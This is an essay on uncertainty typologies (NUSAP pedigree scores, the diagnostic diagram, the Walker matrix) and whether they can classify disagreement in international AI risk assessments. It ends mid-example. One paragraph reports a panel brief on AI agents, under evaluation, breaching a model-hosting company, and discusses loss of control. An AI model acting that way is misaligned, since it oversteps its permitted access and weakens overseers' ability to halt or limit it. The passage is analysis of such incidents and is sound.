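# Uncertainty typologies (NUSAP, the Walker matrix and their relatives) as tools for classifying disagreement about AI risk

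## Why assessors sort uncertainty into kinds

An uncertainty typology sorts what people do not know about a question into named kinds, so that they can find and report each kind and handle it differently. Environmental scientists and risk analysts built the typologies described here, starting in about 1990, for problems such as climate change, water pollution and genetically modified crops. Two of the best known are NUSAP, a notation that attaches a judgement of quality to a number, and the Walker matrix, which records where in an analysis an uncertainty sits, how deep it is and where it comes from. These typologies may also be useful in disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which share many features with the environmental disputes that prompted the typologies.

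### Assessments, models and expert judgement

A scientific assessment for policy is a review of evidence by experts for people who have to make a decision. The decision-maker sets the question and usually a deadline, and the experts must answer from whatever evidence exists. For instance, a ministry might ask whether herbicide-tolerant rapeseed could give rise to weeds that farmers cannot kill. *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (Krayer von Krauss, 2006) uses that crop as one of its cases. It also describes the political theory behind such assessments, which holds that regulators should intervene only where a development could do harm and that they need facts to justify intervening. Scientists therefore supply legitimacy as well as knowledge, which becomes awkward when there are few facts to go on.

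Most assessments rest on a model, which is any representation of how a system works, from a box-and-arrow diagram to a computer program. Suppose an analyst wants to predict how much nitrate from fertiliser will reach a village well. The structure of her model is that rain carries nitrate down through the soil and bacteria destroy some of it on the way. The inputs are facts about this place, such as rainfall and the amount of fertiliser on the fields. The parameters are quantities inside the model that she holds fixed during a calculation, such as the share of nitrate that bacteria destroy each year. The outcome is the predicted nitrate concentration in the well.

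She can go wrong at any of these points. The rain gauge may be faulty, or the bacterial rate may come from a different soil. Water may also reach the well through a crack in the rock that is missing from the diagram, and then better rainfall data won't correct the prediction.

When measurements are missing, analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their judgement. The analyst chooses the experts, defines the quantity as exactly as possible, and asks for a best estimate, a range or a probability, preferably with reasons. Elicitation can allow an analysis to continue when it would otherwise stop, but the numbers it produces look much like measurements.

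### Two settings: integrated assessment and post-normal science

Integrated assessment combines knowledge from several disciplines, usually by linking their models, to answer a policy question that no single discipline can answer. For climate change, economists project emissions, atmospheric scientists use those projections to estimate temperatures, agronomists use the temperatures to estimate harvests, and economists put a price on the losses.

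People who make a measurement usually have a fair idea of how unreliable it is. Colleagues elsewhere presume that the number is good, and officials have even less to go on. In *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (1992), Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that scientists doing policy-relevant research must use results from fields they do not know intimately, and so cannot judge them as they would judge their own. Typologies offered a way to pass on the makers' doubts along with the number. The Walker matrix, published in 2003 in *Integrated Assessment*, belongs to this tradition.

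Post-normal science is the more philosophical of the two settings. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz coined the term for problems in which facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They contrasted it with what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework. Funtowicz and Ravetz placed problems on two scales, one for the uncertainty of the system and one for the stakes of the decision. They argued that ordinary applied science is adequate only when both are low.

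*Conceptualizing Numbers at the Science–Policy Interface* (Kovacic 2018) recounts Funtowicz and Ravetz's view that "get the facts, then act" is sound advice only where uncertainty is low. Otherwise, decisions have to be made before the facts are known. They wanted an extended peer review, in which people outside the discipline, including those affected by the decision, help judge whether the evidence is good enough for its purpose. A reasonable worry is that this lets interests influence questions of fact. They answered that values already influence the choice of what to study and how much proof to demand, and that it is better to discuss those values openly than to leave them unspoken.

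The important part of the definition for understanding a dispute is that uncertain facts and disputed values occur together. Two parties may argue for years about a measurement when their real disagreement is about how much risk other people should bear.

### The complaint about error bars

People usually report uncertainty as an error bar, an interval around an estimate. Its width normally reflects how much repeated measurements or samples vary. Costanza and colleagues complained that standard statistical techniques start from a probability distribution without assessing how well anyone knows it. They did not object to the calculation itself.

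They illustrated the point with a marksman whose sights are out of line. His shots are precise because they cluster tightly, but they land in the wrong place. Anyone who can see the target can see the error. In most research the true value is hidden, so scientists can calculate only how tightly their results cluster. To judge how close the results are to the true value, they rely on experience of how the instruments and the system behave. Precision and reliability are independent, so a poor method can produce a narrower range than a thoroughly reliable one.

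How much this matters depends on the relative size of the errors. Costanza and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who thought random variability tended to be small beside other uncertainties in the big problems of the day. He found it "simply swamped" in assessments of the health risks of chemicals and the effects of human activity on the ozone layer. Scarce data make the problem worse because the analyst must assume a shape for the distribution. Whether a faint environmental effect is statistically significant may then depend more on that assumption than on the readings.

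Kovacic retells a joke Funtowicz and Ravetz used to illustrate false precision. A museum attendant tells visitors that a fossil is 56,000,012 years old, because it was 56,000,000 years old when he started the job twelve years ago. His arithmetic is correct, but he treats the zeros as an exact count when they show only the order of magnitude.

Scientists had been sorting uncertainty for centuries, though not under that name. Costanza and colleagues point out that mathematicians devised probability theory in the seventeenth century for games of chance, that a calculus of errors followed in the early nineteenth to deal with the limits of instruments, and that statistics grew up around counting people and trade. No tool existed for doubt about assumptions or about whether anyone understood the causes at all, both of which Krayer von Krauss says the statistical notion of uncertainty leaves out.

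An adviser who estimates a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident knows that the figure needs many qualifications. Lay readers will not follow if she writes them all out, but leaving them out conveys a certainty she does not have. A compact, standard vocabulary for kinds of uncertainty was supposed to let her state the qualifications briefly and clearly.

A good reply to the complaint is that, on the Bayesian view, probability measures a person's degree of belief, so any doubt, including doubt about the model, can be included by widening the distribution. Costanza and colleagues grant that such probabilities describe spread well. But they argue that doubt about the distribution itself would need a probability distribution over probability distributions, and they see no easy way to interpret one.

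The Bayesian reply is probably adequate for one person making one decision, but it is less helpful with a disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the chance of some disaster at 1% and another at 20%. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the two have seen different data, hold different models of the cause, or define "disaster" differently. They might also agree on 1% but disagree about whether that risk is tolerable.

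### How international AI assessments report disagreement

Two international efforts now assess AI for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief that September.

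The Safety Report was meant to report dissent from the beginning. When an interim version came out in 2024, the UK government said that it highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described how experts disagreed about what AI could already do as well as about the likelihood of extreme risks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It also distinguishes risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks for which the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It provides forecasts and four scenarios for the future, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it attributes the uncertainty of forecasts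 to technical breakthroughs, economic conditions and the responses of institutions.

The summary and introduction cover disagreement only briefly. Contributors "differ on some points", but the introduction does not list them. Some economists expect new work to make up for job losses, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages significantly. A reader learns both positions but cannot tell whether the economists disagree about the early employment figures, how fast economies create new kinds of work, or how capable AI will become.

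The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has an explicit mandate to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Its preliminary report (2026) states that members broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point, and it does not record who dissents from what. In places it notes only that experts are divided, for example over whether recent elections saw AI-enabled interference. It also lists, by subject, seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. This list mixes different kinds of problem. For environmental effects, the Panel reports a lack of standardised measurement, which is a shortage of data. For productivity, the open question is whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy, which is a question about how to model the economy.

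The Panel explains disagreement most fully on economics. It reports that forecasts span an order of magnitude because analysts make different assumptions about adoption, the creation of new tasks, and parameters for substitution and scale. But some of the spread comes from comparing forecasts of different things, so a person could accept the low, middle and high forecasts without contradiction. The lowest put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years. The middle ones project gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher. The highest, a roughly tenfold rise in output, assumes full automation.

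One footnote in the same report comes close to a diagnosis. It concerns a large elicitation of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and expert forecasters, who gave forecasts of the US economy under different scenarios for AI progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the vast majority of the disagreement lay within scenarios and not between them. The method is a variance decomposition, which in its textbook form is

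Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]),

where Y is a forecast and S is the scenario. The total spread equals the average spread within each scenario plus the spread between the scenario averages. Take invented figures: three experts forecast growth of 0, 1 and 2% if AI progress is slow, and 1, 2 and 3% if it is fast, with equal weight on each case. The spread within each scenario is 2/3, the spread between the averages is 1/4, and so about 73% of the total lies within scenarios. Asking these experts to suppose the same rate of AI progress would leave most of their disagreement standing.

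The Panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not about whether AI advances. It seems right that the debate is not about whether AI advances, since the decomposition shows that a shared assumption about AI progress would not end it. But the decomposition doesn't establish that the debate is about labour markets, because the spread within scenarios includes disagreement from every source other than the scenario. That would include different views about the speed of adoption or growth without AI, and different readings of the scenario's wording. The decomposition therefore doesn't show what would end the dispute.

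The two bodies also define loss of control differently. In February Bengio and colleagues described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief uses the term "loss of control" when people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or halt it. The Panel found that halting this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today.

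The two judgements look like a reversal. New data explain part of it, since the February edition drew on evidence published before December 2025 and the breach came the following summer. But the definition also changed. An incident that people managed to halt falls outside the February definition, because they regained control, while it may well count under the September one. The Panel separates observation (what the incident shows) from extrapolation (what might happen with more capable agents), but it doesn't point out the change of definition.

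Neither body sets out a general scheme for classifying disagreements in these passages, though the Panel's economists show that parts of one are feasible. The typologies already have names for many of the distinctions such a scheme would need, but their makers designed them for a single analysis and the doubts of the people who produced it. The sides in a dispute may not share an analysis, so it is an open question whether people can use a typology made for uncertainty to find out what a dispute is about.

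## NUSAP and pedigree scores

NUSAP applies to single numbers, such as a forecast of warming or a country's yearly emissions. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed it in 1990 and named it after the initials of its five qualifiers: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the two experts who put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 20%, the assessment and pedigree should show what each figure is based on.

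### The five qualifiers

The numeral is usually an ordinary number. In its catalogue of uncertainty tools, the Dutch environmental assessment agency (RIVM/MNP, 2004) also allows expressions such as "a million", which are not meant to be exact to the last digit. The unit is what the numeral counts and may include a date, as in 1983 dollars.

The spread is the range around the numeral. Analysts write it as a ± term, a percentage or a "factor of". They may get it from statistics or from Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions.

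The assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the number. It can be a word such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic", or an estimate of systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. Some laboratories report two ± terms, one for scatter and one for systematic error. RIVM/MNP warn that scientists can estimate systematic error well only in retrospect, and that it may then surprise them. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number and what supports it.

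Costanza and colleagues illustrated the notation with a climate prediction from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. The institute had predicted that the Earth's average temperature would rise by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over about forty years. With all five qualifiers, that becomes

3 °C ± 50% [0.5] {2, 2, 2}

The square brackets hold the assessment, a grade from 0 to 1. The curly brackets hold the pedigree, here three scores out of 4 for theory, data and acceptance by other scientists. Theory got a 2 because researchers had computer models of carbon dioxide and temperature but no effective theory behind them. Data got a 2 because most inputs were calculated and few came from instruments. Acceptance was medium, also a 2. The grade is the total score divided by the maximum, 6/12 = 0.5. Costanza and colleagues concluded that, when the prediction is properly expressed,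 people learn more from it about their ignorance than about the biosphere.

Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted the notation to express three sorts of uncertainty. Spread expresses inexactness, how widely the plausible values scatter. Assessment expresses unreliability, the possibility that the whole range is in the wrong place. Pedigree describes the border with ignorance by recording which kinds of support a number lacks. For the climate prediction, it records that scientists had no tested theory and few direct measurements. But a scorer can mark a number down only for gaps she can recognise, so pedigree can't account for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

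In the climate example, the assessment is the average of the pedigree scores, so it adds no information to them. Most later studies also average the scores, call the result "strength", and report it alongside the spread or the influence of the number.

### The pedigree matrix

A bare score from 0 to 4 would mean something different to each scorer. A pedigree matrix reduces this problem by describing each score in words. The criteria vary with the kind of information, but many studies use some version of the one that RIVM/MNP reproduce for data on emissions. In condensed form it reads:

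| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, large samples, direct measurement | Best practice in an established discipline | Compared with independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good fit | Field or historical data, small samples measured directly | Reliable and in common use | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
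| 2 | Well correlated, but a different quantity | Modelled or measured indirectly | Acceptable, with limited agreement on its reliability | Compared with data that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak and very indirect comparison |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The columns are independent. Suppose the analyst studying nitrate in a village well has no record of the fertiliser used on the surrounding fields, and uses sales figures for the whole province instead. If those figures are complete and carefully audited, they score high for empirical basis and method, but their proxy score is low because they are for a different area.

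The proxy column is useful in disputes where two experts give different numbers because they have measured different things under one name. RIVM/MNP include such differences in definition among the problems the column should catch. A careful scorer should notice them when she asks how well each number represents the quantity in question, but she can only answer that if someone has already settled what the quantity is.

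The three-column matrix of Costanza and colleagues came closer to scoring disagreement directly. Its acceptance column ran from 0 (no acceptance) to 4 (accepted by everyone except cranks), and a field with competing schools scored 2. The later matrix has no such column and includes peer opinion mainly through the score for method. Other matrices replace or add criteria, and some score assumptions instead of data.

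### From scores to strength

To summarise a pedigree in one figure, analysts add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 4n,

where n is the number of criteria and each s is a score from 0 to 4. A number with full marks has a strength of 1.

A Dutch case shows the calculation with real scores. The Netherlands monitors emissions of volatile organic compounds, which evaporate from paint and thinner. The yearly total comes from sales and import statistics combined with several guesses, for instance about how much thinner painters add. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, describe how they elicited scores for the inputs through expert interviews. Four of the inputs came out as follows:

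| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| National sales of paint to industry | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| Volatile content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5/16 = 0.28 |
| Thinner added to do-it-yourself paint | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The scores clearly separate the sales statistics from the guesses. They also show that averaging can hide a weakness. The figure for sales to industry has a respectable strength of 0.69, although almost nobody had checked it against anything else.

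### The diagnostic diagram

A weak number matters little if the result hardly depends on it. The diagnostic diagram therefore plots each input by its influence on the result (vertical axis) and its strength (horizontal axis). The horizontal axis runs from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so weak, influential inputs appear at the top right. Users call this corner the danger zone, though it has no sharp boundary.

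Inputs at the top left have a large influence and strong support. Van der Sluijs and colleagues attribute the resulting uncertainty to the system itself, for example to real variation in the weather, which better research would not remove. Inputs at the bottom right are poorly known, but correcting them would barely change the answer. On this reasoning, research money should go first to inputs at the top right, which are influential but poorly known.

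In the paint case, the experts also gave a probability distribution for each input. A Monte Carlo analysis put total emissions for 1998 at 52 kilotonnes, with 95% of the simulated values within ±15%. The most problematic input in the diagram was the volatile content of imported paint, which had a strength of 0.28. The ±15% range therefore depends partly on a distribution that experts had to supply for an input that was close to a guess. The interviews also revealed five disputable assumptions in the calculation and 15 sources of error.

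People who draw the diagram have to agree on what influence means. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found this out when seven experts tried using NUSAP to assess whether European children who ate a lot of chocolate made with contaminated Chinese milk powder could exceed the safe intake of melamine, an industrial chemical. They judged the figure for chocolate consumption to be the weakest of three inputs, and more influential than the next weakest, the concentration of melamine in the powder.

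*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) reports that the group could have understood influence in two ways. One is the effect of a change in the input. The other also takes account of how far the input could plausibly move and how it interacts with other inputs. If an input has a steep effect but its value is known to within 1%, it may be high on the diagram in the first sense and low in the second.

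### The TIMER energy model

The best-known test of NUSAP on a large model concerned TIMER, a Dutch computer model of the world's energy system. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had used TIMER in developing its scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario* (2001), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency now called PBL, examined which inputs made the projected carbon dioxide emissions uncertain in one of these scenarios, B1. The team used five tools. The three that matter most here are a screening of the inputs, a workshop and a diagnostic diagram. The team also applied a quality checklist and compared six energy models to get some idea of the effect of model structure.

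TIMER has about 300 input variables, far too many for experts to discuss one by one. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, explain that they first screened them with the Morris method. It changes one input at a time and records the change in the output. In its usual form, the effect of input i is

EEᵢ = [y(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − y(x₁, …, xₖ)] / Δ,

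where y is the model's output, k is the number of inputs and Δ is the size of the step. The analyst repeats this from many starting points. A large average effect marks an influential input. An effect that varies a lot between starting points shows that the output does not respond in a straight line or that the input's influence depends on the other inputs. For instance, if energy demand is population multiplied by energy use per person, an extra million people matter more in a run where each person uses a lot. The method is also cheap. With 300 inputs and ten starting points, it needs 10 × 301 = 3,010 runs, while trying every combination of just two values per input would need 2³⁰⁰.

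The team varied the inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 times their default values, and about a third of the inputs had an appreciable effect on emissions. They supplemented these with inputs that one of TIMER's modellers considered especially uncertain, then sorted the resulting 39 parameters into 18 clusters by similarity.

Nineteen specialists in energy economics, energy systems and uncertainty then met for two days in June 2001 at Loosdrecht in the Netherlands. They worked in three parallel groups, with one card for each cluster. After discussing a card, each expert scored it individually on proxy, empirical basis, method and validation. A fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, was included because the theory of energy systems was still at an early stage. They also judged how far each parameter depended on preferences or political considerations.

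Three parameters came out close to the danger zone:

- Structural change, meaning shifts in what an economy produces. It strongly affects energy demand, but energy models represent it in a highly idealised way, with little theory or data behind it and poor validation.
- The B1 population scenario. More people use more energy, and the experts judged the support for the scenario to be moderate, slightly better than for structural change.
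- Autonomous energy efficiency improvement, the gain in efficiency that the model assumes will happen whatever energy costs. The theory is fairly weak and there are few data to check it against, though the experts differed over whether its strength was weak or moderate.

These results are plausible, and Van der Sluijs and colleagues say that each makes intuitive sense. But they depend less on the strength axis than the diagram suggests, and probably mostly on influence. Most of the average strengths lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the team acknowledged that this made it hard to separate parameters by strength. To explain the narrow range, they suggested that the experts in each group had converged during discussion, that averaging had cancelled out differences, and that the field's theory might be at a uniformly early stage.

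The measure of influence also has a weakness, because every input was varied by the same 50%, regardless of how well it was known. Forecasters can probably predict world population some decades ahead more precisely than they can predict how fast solar power will get cheaper, so varying both equally may overstate the importance of population.

An input's influence comes from the model, which may represent that input badly. The team gave the example of a factor for the depletion of nuclear fuel, which had moderate influence and a strength between almost none and weak. Its influence might be much larger in a model that accounted for depletion better, so the team advised readers to watch very weak inputs even in the lower part of the diagram.

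Scores for theory were slightly higher than those for empirical basis, and scores for validation were consistently low, as one might expect for scenarios of the future. Van der Sluijs and colleagues inferred that energy modelling was a young science, in which more research might at first increase uncertainty by revealing new complications. They expected emission projections to keep changing over the following decade. If they were right, a widening range of estimates does not by itself mean that a field is doing badly.

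Among the participants who answered a survey afterwards, 62% called the workshop useful and 38% very useful. This is good evidence that specialists will accept two days of scoring, but little evidence that the method picked the right three parameters. Testing that would require improving those parameters and seeing how much the projections changed.

One weakness RIVM/MNP still list is that NUSAP suits only simple calculations with few parameters. The TIMER study worked around this limitation by screening the model's inputs first, but this left most of them without a pedigree score.

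### Carrying grades through arithmetic

Policy figures usually come out of a calculation, so grading each input is not enough. Costanza and colleagues proposed rules for working out the grade of the result. These differ from the rules for spread, which follows the simple calculus of errors, in which absolute errors add up in addition and subtraction, and percentage errors add up in multiplication and division.

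For a sum, the grade is the average of the grades of the terms, weighted by their size. If E has grade e and F has grade f, then

grade of (E + F) = (E·e + F·f) / (E + F).

For a product, the grade is that of the weakest factor:

grade of (G × H) = min(g, h).

Subtraction normally uses the same weighted average as addition, but subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies their relative error. For example, 95 ± 1 minus 92 ± 1 gives 3 ± 2, so the spread grows from about 1% to about 66%. A separate rule therefore lowers the grade according to the ratio of the difference to the average spread. Above a ratio of 5 there is no penalty, below 2 the grade falls by half, and in between the penalty changes linearly. If the average spread is that of the two original numbers, the ratio in this example is 3 and the grade falls by a third, say from 0.6 to 0.4.

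When analysts estimate a quantity by two independent methods and the results nearly agree, the grade of the average rises by up to half, because two flawed methods are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance.

Costanza and colleagues tried out the rules on the economic value of wetlands in Louisiana. One method added up what people would pay for separate benefits. Fishing, trapping, recreation and protection from storms came to about $170 per acre per year, with a grade of 0.6. An earlier study had left question marks for two further benefits, the value of keeping the wetlands available for future use and the value people place on their mere existence. In NUSAP form the team felt able to enter $500 ± 50% for these, with a pedigree of {1, 0, 1} and a grade of 0.2. The total was then about $700, and its grade was

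(170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 670 ≈ 0.3.

The other method estimated value from the solar energy that the wetland plants capture. It also gave $700, with a grade of 0.5. Because the two estimates agreed, the team applied the bonus, which raised the average of their grades (0.3 and 0.5) from 0.4 to 0.6. The combined estimate therefore has a better grade than either one alone.

This step is hard to accept because the agreement comes almost entirely from the weakest number in the calculation, the $500 guess. Without it, the first method gives about a quarter of the value that the second does. It is also unclear whether the two methods are independent. Costanza and his co-workers had published the energy estimate in 1989, so the team knew it when they chose a figure for the missing benefits. They say that the figure came from studies of other areas, which may well be true, but the notation has no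 place to record the order of the estimates.

The last step turned the yearly value into a present value by dividing it by a discount rate of 5% ± 50%. That rate had a grade of 0.4, so the grade of the result fell to 0.4 and the spread grew to ±80%. The discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts if it arrives later, and people may disagree about it because they differ in how much they care about future generations. NUSAP treats the rate as a poorly supported number, so someone who read only its pedigree, {1, 3, 1}, might conclude that more research was the remedy.

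Costanza and colleagues called the rules a first sketch and expected others to modify the details. They cared more about the principle that a calculation should have a standard check on the quality of its inputs. EFSA's later description of NUSAP contains no such arithmetic and lists as a weakness that the method does not evaluate the combined effect of several uncertainties.

### What an average of ranks means

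Pedigree scores are ordinal. A 4 for validation is better than a 3, but the scale doesn't define how much better, and a 2 for proxy is not necessarily worth the same as a 2 for method. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* argues that combining scores across criteria and experts lacks a theoretical basis and produces a scale without a defined meaning. It gives NUSAP the lowest of five ratings for the meaning of its output, but adds that the combined scores can still serve as a relative measure of strength.

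That reply is only partly right, because the spacing between scores can change which parameter ranks higher. Suppose one parameter scores 4, 4, 0, 0 and another scores 3, 2, 2, 2. Their averages are 2 and 2.25, so the second looks stronger. If top-scoring evidence, such as an exact measure or a controlled experiment, deserves more credit and counts as 6 instead of 4, the averages become 3 and 2.25. The first parameter then looks stronger, although the judgements about which evidence is better haven't changed.

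When one parameter scores higher than another on every criterion, no choice of spacing or weights can reverse their order. In the paint study, the sales figures for do-it-yourself paint scored higher than the estimate of thinner use in all four columns. The order is less secure when the scores are closer. The thinner used by industry scored 2, 1, 2, 0, for a strength of 0.31, against 0.28 for the volatile content of imported paint, but doubling the weight of the empirical column reverses their order.

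Costanza and colleagues anticipated some of this. They called the grade a "simple and suggestive index" and warned against building it into very precise mathematics. The TIMER team gave every criterion equal weight and advised readers to look up the separate scores of any parameter the diagram highlights. They also drew kite diagrams, which show the lowest and highest scores the experts gave on each criterion. PBL recommends these partly because they avoid averaging the experts' scores, which is a controversial practice in elicitation.

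*Cheat sheet for model uncertainty assessment* (Stein, Kearns and colleagues, 2020), a guide for people who build models at the drug company Novartis, offers a more relaxed defence, which is that thinking carefully about a model's uncertainty matters more than the exact scores. RIVM/MNP similarly advise interviewers to ask for and record the reason behind every score. In a dispute these reasons are probably the most useful part of the exercise, since an opponent can learn far more from an expert's reason for giving a 1 for proxy than from the 1 itself.

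### Good support and wide uncertainty

A strength near 1 can also be misread as near certainty about the number. A century of careful rainfall measurements deserves top scores, but next year's rainfall may still vary by 40%. NUSAP treats spread and pedigree as separate qualifiers, so anyone who quotes the strength should quote the spread with it. RIVM/MNP warn against the opposite mistake of reading low scores as a sign of bad science. They call it "physics-envy" when people apply it to whole disciplines, and argue that quality depends on how scientists manage uncertainty. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Comparing and integrating the NUSAP notational scheme*, see a parallel in risk assessments that supplement the calculated numbers with qualitative judgements about what those numbers leave out.

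The largest group of current users, practitioners of life-cycle assessment, does not keep the two separate. Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, and its standard databases and software convert pedigree scores into probability distributions. *Assessment of the environmental impacts of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Mid-Sized Telescope* (2024), a typical case, rates how accurately each input was known and how well it matched an entry in the ecoinvent database, then converts the ratings into uncertainty factors. It also uses a base factor of 1.05 for energy, materials and manufacturing, and of 2 for transport.

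The usual formula in this field combines a base factor U₀ with a pedigree factor U₁ as

U = exp √[(ln U₀)² + (ln U₁)²],

and the true value then probably lies between the estimate divided by U and the estimate multiplied by U. With an illustrative pedigree factor of 1.5, U is about 1.50 for a material and 2.23 for transport. With perfect scores the pedigree factor is 1, and U falls only to the base factors of 1.05 and 2. The base factor thus builds in the point that good support does not remove uncertainty. The formula also assumes that poor support always widens the range by a known amount, and the pedigree scores themselves provide no evidence for that.

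Conversion makes doubts about quality count towards the total uncertainty, which the diagnostic diagram cannot do. But a reader who sees only the final range can't tell whether it is wide because transport varies or because the analyst had poor sources. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026), which examines life-cycle assessment of information technology, warns that conversion is another layer of modelling with its own assumptions and errors, and that people may apply it outside its proper scope. It contrasts the method with Bayesian ones, in which new measurements update the distribution directly. It also points out that varying the parameters cannot always account for uncertainty from the choice of method. Two analysts could agree on every pedigree score and still get different answers because they built different models.

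## The Walker matrix of location, level and nature

The Walker matrix is an inventory of all the uncertainties in an analysis, whereas a pedigree grades one number at a time. It has a row for disagreements between analysts who agree on every number but have built different models. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, who worked at Dutch and Danish universities and at the Dutch environmental assessment agency, introduced the matrix in *Defining Uncertainty* (2003). They complained that analysts used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty and the same term for different kinds, so they tried to fit every kind they found in the literature into one scheme.

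Walker and colleagues define uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism". This definition covers both the roll of a die and a missing theory. It also makes uncertainty more than a shortage of information, which fits the TIMER team's view that more research can at first increase uncertainty.

The matrix covers only what Walker and colleagues call the modellers' view, meaning doubts about a model's results and the conclusions analysts draw from them. It leaves out policymakers' uncertainty about how to value those results, for instance how much environmental damage to accept in return for lower costs. Critics soon objected that this omission may include the most important uncertainties. The omission matters for disputes because two people who accept the same forecast but care about different consequences would fill in the matrix identically.

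### Location

The location of an uncertainty is the part of the analysis where it arises. There are five, and all but the first appeared in the example of nitrate in a village well:

- **Context** is the boundary of the problem and the choice of question. A mistake here gives a good answer to the wrong question.
- **Model** uncertainty is mostly about structure. Several structures may be plausible, or none may be adequate. There is also technical uncertainty from faults in software or hardware, such as the flaw in an early Pentium processor that caused errors in some calculations.
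- **Inputs** include outside forces that change the system, such as prices, as well as data on its present state. Policymakers control some of these forces but not others.
- **Parameters** are sometimes exact, like π, or so well measured that nobody doubts them, like the strength of gravity at a particular place. Analysts choose the rest from experience or calibrate them, which means adjusting them until the model reproduces past measurements.
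- **Outcome** uncertainty is the combined effect of all the others on the result.

An analyst can move uncertainty from one location to another by changing the model. A model with few parameters may represent the system badly, and then most of the uncertainty is in its structure. A more detailed model may fit the past data well, but if those data contain too little information to fix all its parameters, the uncertainty moves to the parameters. Walker and colleagues note that adding detail can make the outcome more uncertain.

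### Level

The level of an uncertainty is its depth, on a scale from determinism, where people know everything precisely (which never happens), to total ignorance, where they do not even know that they do not know. Three levels lie between these extremes.

Statistical uncertainty, such as measurement error, is uncertainty that an analyst can describe adequately in statistical terms. With scenario uncertainty, the analyst can give a range of possible outcomes but does not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how probable any of them is. With recognised ignorance, she knows that she does not understand the mechanisms and has only a weak scientific basis for building scenarios. Walker and colleagues divide recognised ignorance into a reducible part and an irreducible part, which they call indeterminacy.

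Walker and colleagues place the border between statistical and scenario uncertainty where the analyst stops using a continuous range of outcomes with probabilities and starts choosing a few separate possibilities without them. This conflates whether the outcomes are continuous with whether they have probabilities. Separate possibilities can also have probabilities, as the outcomes of a dice roll do. Later versions of the scale use only the probabilities.

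On this scale, an error bar covers only the statistical level. The deeper levels matter more if the model describes relationships poorly, or if its calibration data do not represent the conditions in which people will use it.

The level of uncertainty should also influence the plan. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his voyage around the world years in advance. Lewis and Clark, who explored the western United States, knew that they would come to forks in the route but not where or when, so they needed a plan they could easily change.

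### Nature

The nature of an uncertainty is its origin. More research may reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge, but it may not help with variability, which comes from variation in the thing itself.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. A fair coin lands heads half the time, but variability means nobody can predict the next throw. If the coin may be biased, people also have epistemic uncertainty about how often it lands heads, which they can reduce by throwing it many times.

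Their other example, from a textbook by Morgan and Henrion, is the weight of newborn babies in Washington, D.C. Hospital records for the year 2000 could give an almost exact distribution of weights. The differences between babies are variability rather than a gap in knowledge. But when the textbook appeared in 1990, nobody could be sure of the average or spread of the distribution for 2020.

Some invented figures show why the distinction is useful. Suppose individual weights have a standard deviation of 500 g, and forecasters are unsure of the 2020 average by 100 g. The uncertainty about one baby's weight is then

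√(500² + 100²) ≈ 510 g.

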